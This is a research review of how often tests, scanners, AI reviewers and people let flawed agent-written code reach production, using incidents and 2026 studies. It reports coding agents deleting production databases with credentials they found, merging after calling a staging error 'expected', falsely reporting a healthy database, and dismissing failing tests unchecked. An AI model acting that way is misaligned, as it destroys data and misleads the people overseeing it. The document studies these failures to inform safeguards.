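The argument resumed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one incident kept customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. Someone deleted the reference to AI before the staff meeting about the outages.

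The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. But an Amazon spokesperson denied that the rule existed, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Amazon said in a statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed the outage on the engineer's error and on systems that let the error spread too far. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

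These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if no AI wrote the code. The briefing covered several months, while Amazon's denial covered only one week's incidents. The two sides do contradict each other on the approval rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a wider 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required two reviews of every change. Such a requirement could apply to all code, so Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI.

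If Amazon's account is accurate, an AI tool's mistake reached the live site in March because an engineer trusted advice they could have checked, so the incident is not an example of agent-written code getting through a pipeline. Rogelberg reports that Amazon first publicly attributed the six-hour outage to "a software code deployment", which describes how the faulty change reached the site but not who or what wrote it.

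### A migration that passed five AI reviewers

*SAM's Journal*, an undated entry in a development diary, describes the closest match to an agent-written script that passes review and then destroys data. The diary is written in the voice of SAM, a system that manages coding agents. Those agents also work on SAM's own code.

One of these agents had to add two columns to a table called `projects` in a SQLite database. SQLite can do this with one short command per column. The agent instead wrote a migration that created a new table, copied the rows into it, deleted the old table and renamed the new one `projects`. Engineers use this method for changes that SQLite's simpler commands can't make.

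Several other tables contained rows that belonged to particular projects, such as tasks and stored passwords. Each of these tables had a cascade rule that deleted a project's rows if the project was deleted. When the migration deleted the old `projects` table, the rules emptied the other tables too. (There were seven of these tables according to the diary's text, but eight according to its diagram.) The agent had included a command to switch the rules off, but the command didn't protect the data on the hosting service, Cloudflare, and SAM never established why.

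Five AI reviewers had examined the pull request, one each for task completion, Go code, Cloudflare, interface design and security. The Cloudflare reviewer wrote a section on "migration safety" that covered column types, default values and copying data, but none of the five checked which other tables depended on `projects`. The new feature had also produced an error in staging, but the agent labelled the error "expected" and merged the change. The pipeline then ran the migration and reported success. Cloudflare keeps a 30-day history of each database, so SAM could restore the data to its state two minutes before the migration.

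Here the pipeline ran its instructions as written. Unlike the missing login dates in the invented example, the relevant facts were in the project's own files, because earlier migrations declared all the cascade rules. An automated check could have found them, and SAM later added one. A rehearsal on Cloudflare that counted the rows in every table before and after would also have exposed the problem. On a developer's own computer, the command to switch off the rules might have worked, and the rehearsal would then have passed.

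Four of the five reviewers had specialities that gave them little reason to look for cascade rules, so the project effectively had closer to one reviewer than five for this error. The diary has no record of a human reviewer, and one project is not enough to show how often a person would have caught the mistake.

### Comparing the cases

The table lists the incidents by the route that the harmful change took to the live system.

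| Incident | Route to the live system | Role of a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's own database connection | Absent |
| AWS cost tool, December 2025 | Disputed; a role had the wrong permissions | Unclear |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Terraform, which the agent ran on a laptop | Absent for infrastructure |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | An engineer who followed an AI tool's advice | Unclear |
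| PocketOS, April 2026 | A call to the hosting provider with a token the agent found | Bypassed |
| 87 deleted tables | A database tool whose settings pointed to production | Absent |
| Wisp, published July 2026 | An inspection command on a developer's computer | Bypassed |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | The same inspection command, with direct access | Absent |
| SAM, undated | A merged migration | Did what it was told |

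Six of the seven cases in which a database lost data involved an agent with direct access. The risk of each route also depends on how many changes agents make through it, and none of these accounts includes the number of changes that went well. If agents make six times as many database changes directly as through pipelines, the two routes have the same accident rate.

The details of the cases are better evidence than the count. In all six, the agent needed credentials that a pipeline would normally keep from it to run the destructive command, which is a good reason to route an agent's work through a pipeline. But DataTalks.Club and SAM lost data because conventional software correctly carried out a wrong decision.

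### How reliable are the accounts?

Some of the best-known details come from the agents' own explanations, which are weak evidence. PocketOS's founder published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes finding a Supabase database empty. When the user asked, the agent said it had deleted everything while trying to reset a password. But the agent at Wisp reported a healthy database immediately after emptying it. Wisp recommends reading the saved log of the commands an agent ran, because an agent asked about them later will produce a plausible story. Its investigators matched the time of the command in the log with the time of the first new account in the empty database, so Wisp's report is one of the better-supported ones.

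Grigorev's accounts of what the agent said also differ. In his article, he quotes it as saying that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner and simpler. In the interview, he remembers it complaining that deleting resources one by one was boring. In both accounts he saw the command and didn't stop it, which matters more than the agent's wording.

Public incident databases introduce their own errors. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", although he got the data back. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Supabase loss. One dates the loss to early August, although Antipov had written about it on 30 July. A researcher who counted reports rather than events could count that loss three times.

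Companies that sell protective software have an incentive to collect stories of data loss. Madden states that most data losses caused by agents come from a few commands that change database schemas, but gives no figures. Lists like Madden's are useful for finding original reports, but they can't show how common the accidents are.

### Why are there so few reports of merged scripts?

One explanation is that containment works, but its successes rarely become public because nothing breaks. Nolan reports an example from David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. An AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. The company never deployed the code, which Loker said might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

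The other explanation is that teams file these failures as ordinary bugs. When an agent deletes a database directly, the owner can see what happened and has a striking story to tell. When a merged script deletes it, an employee has usually approved the pull request, and the team may just record a bad deployment. If the script deletes only some of the data, months may pass before anyone notices, and by then few people will ask what wrote the script.

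Records of data loss can leave unclear whether an agent was involved, as two posts on Railway's support forum show. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) asked for help on 22 May 2026 after the same Prisma command that emptied the Wisp and Supabase databases had erased a production database. yura250292 didn't say whether a person or an agent ran the command. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes making the same mistake and says "I ran" the command, which may mean that no agent was involved. Neither user had a usable backup, and Railway refused to restore data lost through users' own actions.

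Another ticket looks more like a pipeline failure. In *Production Postgres database only shows _prisma_migrations* (2026), a user found on 8 June that a production database had lost its application tables after a series of deployments. Railway replied that the database software and its storage were intact and that something had deleted the tables. A faulty migration, written by a person or an agent, could have deleted them, but so could a command that someone ran by hand at about the same time.

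These tickets show that a database can be lost without anyone recording who or what wrote the command that destroyed it. They don't prove that agents are causing hidden losses, but they make the shortage of public cases only weak evidence that pipelines contain agents' errors. To estimate how often agents' changes cause damage, companies would have to record which changes an agent wrote, how many of those they merged, and how many later caused damage. In the meantime, experiments can measure more directly how many flawed changes a check misses by giving it a known set of them.

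## How often do tests, scanners and AI reviewers pass wrong code?

To measure how many wrong changes a check lets through, researchers need changes they know are wrong. Many come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real Python projects. For each task, an agent gets the project's code and a bug report or feature request, then writes a patch (a set of edits). The benchmark counts the task as solved if the patch passes the project's tests.

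### What a mature project's tests let through

Developers wrote those tests to confirm that one particular fix worked, and had no reason to check whether the tests would reject a different fix that was wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had already passed, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place.

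In one task, from the web framework Django, the patch had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original tests used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number. The made-up accounts in the inactive-accounts example have the same weakness, because they all have a login date.

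Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the new tests in two stages. In the first stage, it wrote tests from the bug report, the official fix and the existing tests. A program then identified which lines the fix affects, and GPT-5 added tests for any of those lines that no test had run. In the second stage, GPT-5 wrote deliberately faulty patches that looked reasonable and still passed the tests, then wrote a test to reject each one.

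The second stage helped far more than the extra coverage. The model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Running the missed lines raised this to 198, and the second stage, which added the faulty patches, raised it to 251. Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of code lines the tests run, but a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault changes.

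Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required some detail of the official fix that a different correct patch might lack. They repaired or removed those tests before counting rejected patches. Excluding all 53 tasks would still have left 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches rejected.

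The 19.78% is the share of passing patches that are wrong, but the escape formula needs the miss rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. The same data give a rough estimate of that rate. Thirty agents tried 500 tasks each, for 15,000 attempts, and 3,959 of those failed the original tests. If all the failures were wrong, the agents produced 6,143 wrong patches, and 2,184 of them, or about 36%, passed the original tests. The true rate would be lower if some of the stronger tests are still unfair, and higher if wrong patches passed those tests too.

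People wrote these tests for mature, popular projects. A team with a new migration script rarely has tests as good, and it can't use this method to strengthen them because the method needs a correct fix to start from.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

More often, the agent that wrote the script also writes its tests. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable those tests are. They gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 software features to build in two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked each stage, but the agents never saw the results and had to rely on their own checks.

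The agent's own tests passed at the end of about 74% of the stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so passing the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that the code was right. The agent's tests also passed in about 70% of the stages where the code was wrong. Opus 5.5, the best agent overall, wrote correct code 68.6% of the time when its own tests passed and 68.1% when they failed.

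Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the code was still wrong, and no earlier failure had caused the error. In just over half of these, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification, and its test expected the same wrong result that the code produced. The agents had enough information to anticipate what the hidden tests checked. In a sample of 60 such stages, 46 of the failed expectations were in the specifications or followed from them, and the other 14 followed from the existing code.

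When a test fails, an agent can change either the code or the test, and it usually continues until the two agree, which can leave the same error in both. *TDD-Agent* (2026) studied an agent of this kind and found that most of its failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. In less than 10% of failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a bad test or dropped a good test to keep bad code.

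Some tests miss errors because code that does nothing can pass them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. The model chose a case in which every message had already been read, so the function should change no messages and return 0. The researchers then replaced the whole function with a single line that returns 0, and the test still passed. A test for a deletion script could have the same flaw if it checked only that the script leaves recent accounts alone.

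Agents often carry on even when their own tests fail. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent had run the same test on the original code to check this in only 23 cases. Similarly, SAM's agent labelled an error in staging "expected" and merged the migration that emptied the other tables.

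Agents rarely go back to earlier work, which matters when migrations build on one another. After a stage with wrong code, they did not notice the error in 94.9% of later stages. When their own tests passed in those later stages, the code was right only 24.5% of the time.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) show in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that when an agent writes a script several times from an ambiguous request, the versions often agree. Comparing them can therefore miss a misreading. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

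Richter and Papadakis found that models settled on a single wrong reading in about 3%, 11% and 32% of tasks in three standard benchmarks. The rate rose above 50% in some cases when the tasks were deliberately reworded to be vague or contradictory. The models were older and the tasks short, but the problem matters for any method that treats agreement between attempts as a sign of correctness.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a measurement on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which two programs from different models behaved differently on 57% of inputs, compared with 28% for two programs from the same model. When two programs disagree, the team learns that the request needs clarifying, but not which reading is right.

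### What scanners can see

A scanner checks code, without running it, for patterns that its rules describe as dangerous. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested six scanners on 250 programs that five models had written for security-sensitive tasks. The study identified vulnerable programs using Z3, a solver that searches for an input meeting a set of mathematical conditions. Z3 proved 90 of the programs vulnerable by finding inputs that trigger a fault. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, flagged none of them. The other five scanners together flagged two, and only because those programs also used a risky function for joining text.

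The typical fault was an integer overflow. Suppose a program needs memory for *n* four-byte numbers, so it calculates the size as 4*n* bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³². If *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, then 4*n* is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program allocates four bytes and then tries to write more than a billion numbers into them. The line that allocates the memory looks ordinary, and a reviewer would notice the fault only by working through the arithmetic for a very large *n*.

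Blain and Noiseux then gave each model its own vulnerable programs and asked it to look for security flaws. The models recognised the flaws in 70 of 89 programs (one review timed out), with GPT-4o finding 12 of 18 and Mistral Large all 17. Telling the models in advance to write secure code had reduced the share of programs with flaws only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

Both results need some discounting. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool they compared with the scanners. The models are also old. The solver worked with 32-bit arithmetic, while many servers would do the same multiplication in 64 bits and never reach the limit. Blain and Noiseux also don't report how often the models called safe code vulnerable, and a model that flagged every program would have scored 89 out of 89.

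The mechanism applies to migrations better than the percentages do. A scanner can have rules against dropping a table or deleting from one without a condition. The inactive-accounts script breaks neither rule. Its deletion has a condition, which is wrong only because of how some customers sign in.

### Nine AI reviewers and ninety patches

Many companies now add an AI reviewer, which can reason about what code does, because people can't keep up with the volume of agent-written changes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well such a reviewer works on plausible but wrong patches. In November 2026 they took 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, according to the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* with some corrections that they made afterwards.

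Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the bug report and the project's code, and they could run commands and write their own tests. They couldn't see the official fix, the scoring tests or anything the author had said about the patch. Each review ended with a verdict to accept or reject the patch.

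| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. All three models did better with more effort, although nearly all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches, 6 of them wrong, without any reasoning before answering.

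If 1,000 patches passed the tests and 167 of them were wrong, which is close to the rate for Django in the *SWE-ABS* data, Opus at medium effort would let through about 79 of the wrong ones and block about 48 good ones. The share of correct patches among those it accepted would rise from 83% to 91%. That is a real gain for about ten cents a review, but if a team merged every patch Opus accepted, about one in eleven merged patches would still be wrong.

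The reviewers may have been wrong less often than this. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether each bug report required the behaviour that the failing test checked. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the report might not have required it, and the requirement was clear for only 6. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted 1 of those 6 but 17 of the 32. Excluding the 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23 (35%), and Haiku at high effort accepted 11 (48%). That leaves too few patches to show that high effort beat low. No person has checked the model's classification, so the best setting's miss rate in this experiment could reasonably be anywhere between a third and a half.

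Across all settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those cases their comments described the defect that the stronger test checks for. They may have decided that the bug report didn't require that behaviour, and in some cases they may have been right. But a pipeline that acts only on the verdict will merge the patch and leave the warning in a log that people may never read.

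Opus also remembered some of the official fixes from its training. In reviews where it seemed to use that memory, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have approved patches that resembled the remembered fix without checking where they differed, or those patches may have been harder to judge. A team's private migration would have no remembered fix to mislead the reviewer.

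A second reviewer may add little. In the same data, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were independent, about 13 patches would have got past both, but 21 did. This is the positive covariance that Littlewood and colleagues described. Repeating a review may add nothing. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, it changed none of its verdicts.

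Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that puts every change through an AI review. They have a commercial interest in the subject, but they conclude that no setting they tried is a strong gate by itself.

### Known bugs in real pull requests

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) is a larger study with a more encouraging result. Yang, He and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a test called CRBugBench from pull requests that had contained a real bug. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private code collections at a large company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest someone found it after the merge.

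The AI reviewer gets the pull request and the project, without being told that there is a bug, and lists its comments in order of importance. It succeeds if one of its first five comments identifies the known bug. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, caught 47.7% of the open-source bugs. By July, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9%, for about $3 a review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had reached the main code.

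The newest model Yang and colleagues tested was Opus 5, which is older than the Opus 5.5 that Shen and colleagues used. If the trend has continued, the current rate on open-source bugs is higher than 71.9%.

Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private code than on the open-source code. About a fifth of the gap arose because fewer of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves (22.8%, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks). Finding the other bugs required knowledge of other files, the project or what happens when the program runs. Infrastructure and database changes at a company probably resemble the private tasks more, because so much depends on what the live system contains.

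Reviewers usually opened the right file even when they failed to diagnose the bug. They opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading, and only about 8% of their steps ran any code.

Some AI reviewers relied on what the author said about the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the pull request's description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved the code. This weakness matters particularly for agent-written scripts, because the agent usually writes the description too.

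The two studies' miss rates for AI reviewers, 28% and 45%, measure different things. Yang and colleagues count a bug as caught if it appears in a list of up to five comments, even if the reviewer would have approved the change. They don't report how many of the other comments were false alarms. Shen and colleagues count only the verdict, and their reviewers rejected the patch in 41% of 495 reviews of wrong patches. Counting every review that named the defect, whatever its verdict, would raise the catch rate to 52% (257 reviews).

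The errors also differ. Shen and colleagues chose patches that had passed the tests, which had already removed the more obvious mistakes, while CRBugBench includes many bugs that a person had spotted by reading. People confirmed and fixed every bug in CRBugBench, but many of the Django patches may be wrong only by a strict standard. Neither study is about data migrations, so neither rate can be used directly in the escape formula for a deletion script.

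### Does a different model help?

The usual remedy for shared errors is to have a model from another company do the review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

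Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have done well because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, not because the models differed. Song says the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A weaker model from a third company did no better than Claude alone. Song also had only transcribed records of Claude's reviews, not the original output, and excluded one set as unreliable.

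Yang and colleagues found less benefit from using different models. Three reviews by the same model, merged by an AI coordinator, found 60.8% of the open-source bugs, and three by different models found 59.8%. A single review found 57.3% at less than a third of the price. Prompting the same model for a more complete list of findings helped more, at almost no extra cost.

The evidence AI reviewers read may affect their decisions more than the choice of model does. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites a September 2026 experiment in which models approved or blocked proposals across 2,880 simulated scenarios. When different models voted after reading the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of the risky proposals. With independent sources of evidence, reviewers approved 22.9%. The estimated effect was 40.9 percentage points for changing the source and 11.3 for changing the model.

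*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that models from different families can interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way or overlook the same missing fact about a project, in which case their agreement confirms nothing. In the inactive-accounts example, two models from different companies would still see the same empty login field.

A team can give a reviewer some independence just by withholding the author's notes. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* illustrates this with an invented company that has to stop using an old payments service. One AI assistant searches the code for calls to the service, lists them, replaces them all and passes every check. Those checks are correct for the calls on its list, but a second assistant, given only the code and the written plan, makes its own list and finds more. Some are in files that the build process generates,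 and others are put together by the program while it runs, so the first assistant's search could not have matched them.

### Written specifications

A specification is another source of independent information. It is a statement of what the code should do, written without reference to the code. It can be a set of executable scenarios, each giving a starting situation, an action and the required result. The pipeline runs these like any other test.

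Zietsman (2026) compared such scenarios with AI reviewers that had only the code. The experiments were tiny, with three sets of five functions. Each function had one planted bug, and each reviewer examined it five times. In the first set the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found every one in every review.

The second set broke rules of particular professions. Claude always caught an insurance calculation that treated every year as 365 days long, but it missed a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by a method bond markets don't use. In all five reviews of that function, it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

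For the third set, Zietsman used four AI reviewers, two of them built on Claude models. One function swapped the reserve fuel requirements for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Gemini caught the error every time. Claude misidentified the swapped values as the official ones in all five reviews. None of the four ever caught a broken rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Overall, the reviewers caught the bug in 57 of 100 reviews.

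The scenarios caught all fifteen bugs, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were and acknowledges the advantage this gave them. A real specification would cover some errors and miss others, so the experiments don't show that specifications catch everything. The results do show that a reviewer without access to a rule can be confidently wrong about it, and that switching models helps only if the other model happens to have been trained on the rule. A company's own rules, such as using status code 9 for cancelled orders, usually aren't in any model's training data.

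An accident in the second experiment suggests that a specification helps AI reviewers too. On the first attempt, comments in the code stated the professional rules, so the reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove those comments to test review without a specification. But in the Selenium task, a written statement of intent led every reviewer to approve the code. The effect of such a statement depends largely on whether the reviewer checks the code against it or just believes it, and on whether it came from the person who wanted the change or the agent that made it.

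One test scenario would be enough to catch the error in the inactive-accounts script. In it, a customer signed in yesterday through an employer's system, the last-login field is empty, and the account must still exist after the script runs. The script would fail this test on its first run. But someone has to think of the case beforehand, and anyone who knows about it could just as well have put it in the original request. Writing scenarios is useful partly because it makes people consider such cases while the script is still easy to change.

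### Comparing a migration with a known result

Some migrations have a correct answer to compare with. In Merced's example of moving two hundred database views, the old platform still works and can supply the expected output for every query. The comparison doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of a query, so if the agent misreads one, the two outputs will differ, provided the data include a case where the misreading matters.

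Most conversions from one data format to another have no such answer. Ahmadi's *How an LLM wrote our data migration in two days* describes how Quandri, which makes insurance automation software, dealt with this. The company had to convert records from an internal format to a shared one, with hundreds of fields. Preparing correct outputs by hand for thousands of records would have taken weeks. The team reasoned that a faithful conversion shouldn't lose information, so it measured the share of values in the original records that appeared somewhere in the converted ones.

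A model wrote the conversion code, ran it on thousands of records, received a score and examples of lost values, and tried again. The score rose from 78.5% to 99.76% after about 40 rounds over two ten-hour days. Ahmadi's team had expected the job to take a person five to eight weeks.

The score has two known gaps. It checks that a value survived but not where it ended up, so an insurance deductible attached to the wrong type of cover still counts as preserved. The model could also raise the score by adding a difficult field to the team's list of fields not to convert. A developer who knew insurance therefore spent about ten minutes every couple of rounds reading the list and the model's assumptions. The developer once pointed out that a company financing a purchase is not the insured party.

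Ahmadi's team also asked the same model to criticise the converted records. It found a few mistakes that the score couldn't detect, but Ahmadi considers this far from an independent check because the model has the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing the code. The final code is now in production and runs without a model, though Ahmadi doesn't claim it is error-free.

How much a comparison can prove depends on what the migration is supposed to leave unchanged.

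| Change | What to compare the result with | Errors that the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moving queries to a new platform | The old platform's output on the same data | Mistakes that the old queries already made |
| Converting records to a new format | The values in the original records | Values in the wrong field, and fields wrongly left out |
| Adding a column to a table | All existing rows, in this table and every other | A wrong value in the new column |
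| Deleting inactive accounts | An independent list of active customers, if one exists | Active customers who are missing from that list |

SAM's migration, which was only supposed to add two columns, belongs in the third row. Comparing row counts would have exposed the loss even if neither the agent nor a reviewer understood cascade rules.

A deletion is the hardest case because it is meant to remove data. A score like Quandri's would fall whether the script deleted the right 40,000 accounts or the wrong 160,000. The team can check that every account outside the selection is still intact, but that doesn't show whether the selection was right. The team also needs evidence of activity from a source other than the last-login field. An automated check can compare the selection with that evidence, but somebody first has to realise that the login field isn't enough.

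## How well do people find flaws when they review code?

In most pipelines, the person who approves the pull request has the last chance to notice that the login field isn't enough. Researchers measure how often reviewers notice such flaws by planting one in some code and asking developers to review it. Two detailed experiments of this kind, from 2021 and 2022, used human-written code, so they show what reviewers could do before agents wrote much code. The flaws were security vulnerabilities rather than faulty deletions, but the reviewer's job is similar because in both cases the code works on ordinary inputs and does harm on unusual ones.

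### Planted flaws in human-written code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java from a program that manages employees' holidays. Eighty people got a version with SQL injection, a standard textbook flaw in which the code pastes a user's text straight into a database query, so an attacker can add commands to the query. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, but 65% of the first group found the injection and only 21% of the second found the missing limit.

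Braz and colleagues say the injection was seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52). Reviewers found it about three times as often (65% against 21%).

The researchers then told participants that their code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let anyone who had missed it look again. Twenty more people found it, but 60 of the 146 never did. Some of them mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had also planted that bug, to check that people were taking the task seriously.

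*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how well reviewers find flaws when they know from the start what to look for. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The researchers told them to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, which a reviewer at the end of a pipeline usually knows too. The code had two flaws. When a database query failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break.

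The table gives the results of both experiments. In 2021 the same people reviewed the code again after the warning, while in 2022 a separate group of 41 was told before the review began to look for security problems.

| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found after the warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% |
| No limit on a number (2021) | 21% | 32% |
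| Password written to a log (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated protection for passwords (2022) | 21% | 61% |

Two other groups in 2022 got a security checklist as well as the instruction. Neither did significantly better than the group that got only the instruction, even though one checklist had only seven questions, all relevant to the change.

These rates could be too high or too low for ordinary work. The participants were volunteers who finished an unpaid online task, and Braz and colleagues kept the results of only 150 of the 522 people who opened it in 2022. People who finish such a task probably read more carefully than a busy colleague. But the code was new to all of them, and a colleague would know the project.

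Reviewers can also miss flaws when they are specifically looking for them. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None found all seven known vulnerabilities, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

### Which flaws got past reviewers at Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real flaws rather than planted ones, in code that experienced reviewers had checked for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They searched about 405,000 reviews for comments that mentioned security and confirmed by hand that 516 of the reviews had caught a security defect. They also traced 239 defects that developers had fixed later back to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews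 that had approved those changes.

The researchers collected the caught and missed security defects by different methods, so the proportion caught in their data (516 of 890, or 58%) reflects how they searched, not how often reviewers catch such defects. The data can still show how the caught defects differ from the missed ones.

Reviewers in this sample caught some kinds of flaw far more often than others. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, and 71 of 75 failures to release memory or other resources the program had finished with. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input, 8 of 66 errors in access control, and 3 of 65 uses of a resource after its release. Paul and colleagues explain that a reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from a few lines of code, but may have to run the program or understand much more of it to see that an input check is inadequate.

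Each additional directory that a change touched also cut reviewers' odds of catching a defect by about a quarter. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt that a second approval would have helped much.

Experience has no consistent effect across these studies. People who reviewed code more often did better in the 2021 experiment, but at Chromium OS, reviewers with more past reviews were more likely to miss a security defect. The Chromium OS reviewers with more experience may have had more or harder changes to review.

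### What makes a flaw hard to see

In the 2022 study, nine participants said they missed the password in the log because they were focusing on something other than security, six said they overlooked the line, and four said they lacked the knowledge. The most common reason participants gave for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience. The one person who found the logged password without any instruction worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

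So a reviewer needs to know the fact that exposes the flaw and also has to think of it at the right moment. If *k* is the probability that a reviewer knows the fact, and *a* is the probability that a reviewer who knows it thinks of it while reading, then

probability of finding the flaw = *k* × *a*

An instruction to look for security problems can raise *a*. That would explain why it helped so much with the logged password, since many developers know that passwords don't belong in log files. But the instruction can't raise *k*, and reviewers who had it and still missed MD5 mostly blamed their lack of knowledge.

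Without a prompt, *a* may be low even among reviewers who consider themselves careful. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, more than half of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they focus on during review, only 9 mentioned security, but after the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

Another reason reviewers miss flaws is that a diff doesn't show a check that nobody wrote. Reviewers in the 2021 experiment could recognise SQL injection from the code on the screen, but to find the missing limit they had to imagine a user typing a negative number. Of the 52 reviewers who had missed this flaw, only 7 found it after the warning.

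Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that coding agents can return plausible patches that leave out required behaviour, and that long activity logs and confident summaries often hide the omission.

A flaw can also depend on something outside the displayed change. In CRBugBench, the test of AI reviewers described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if the changed lines alone were enough to reveal it. The odds were lower for larger changes and for changes that mixed ordinary code with tests or settings. Yang and colleagues took their hypotheses from older research on human reviewers, which had found that large or mixed changes get worse reviews and that defects involving code elsewhere are much harder to find.

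### Experiments with AI-written code

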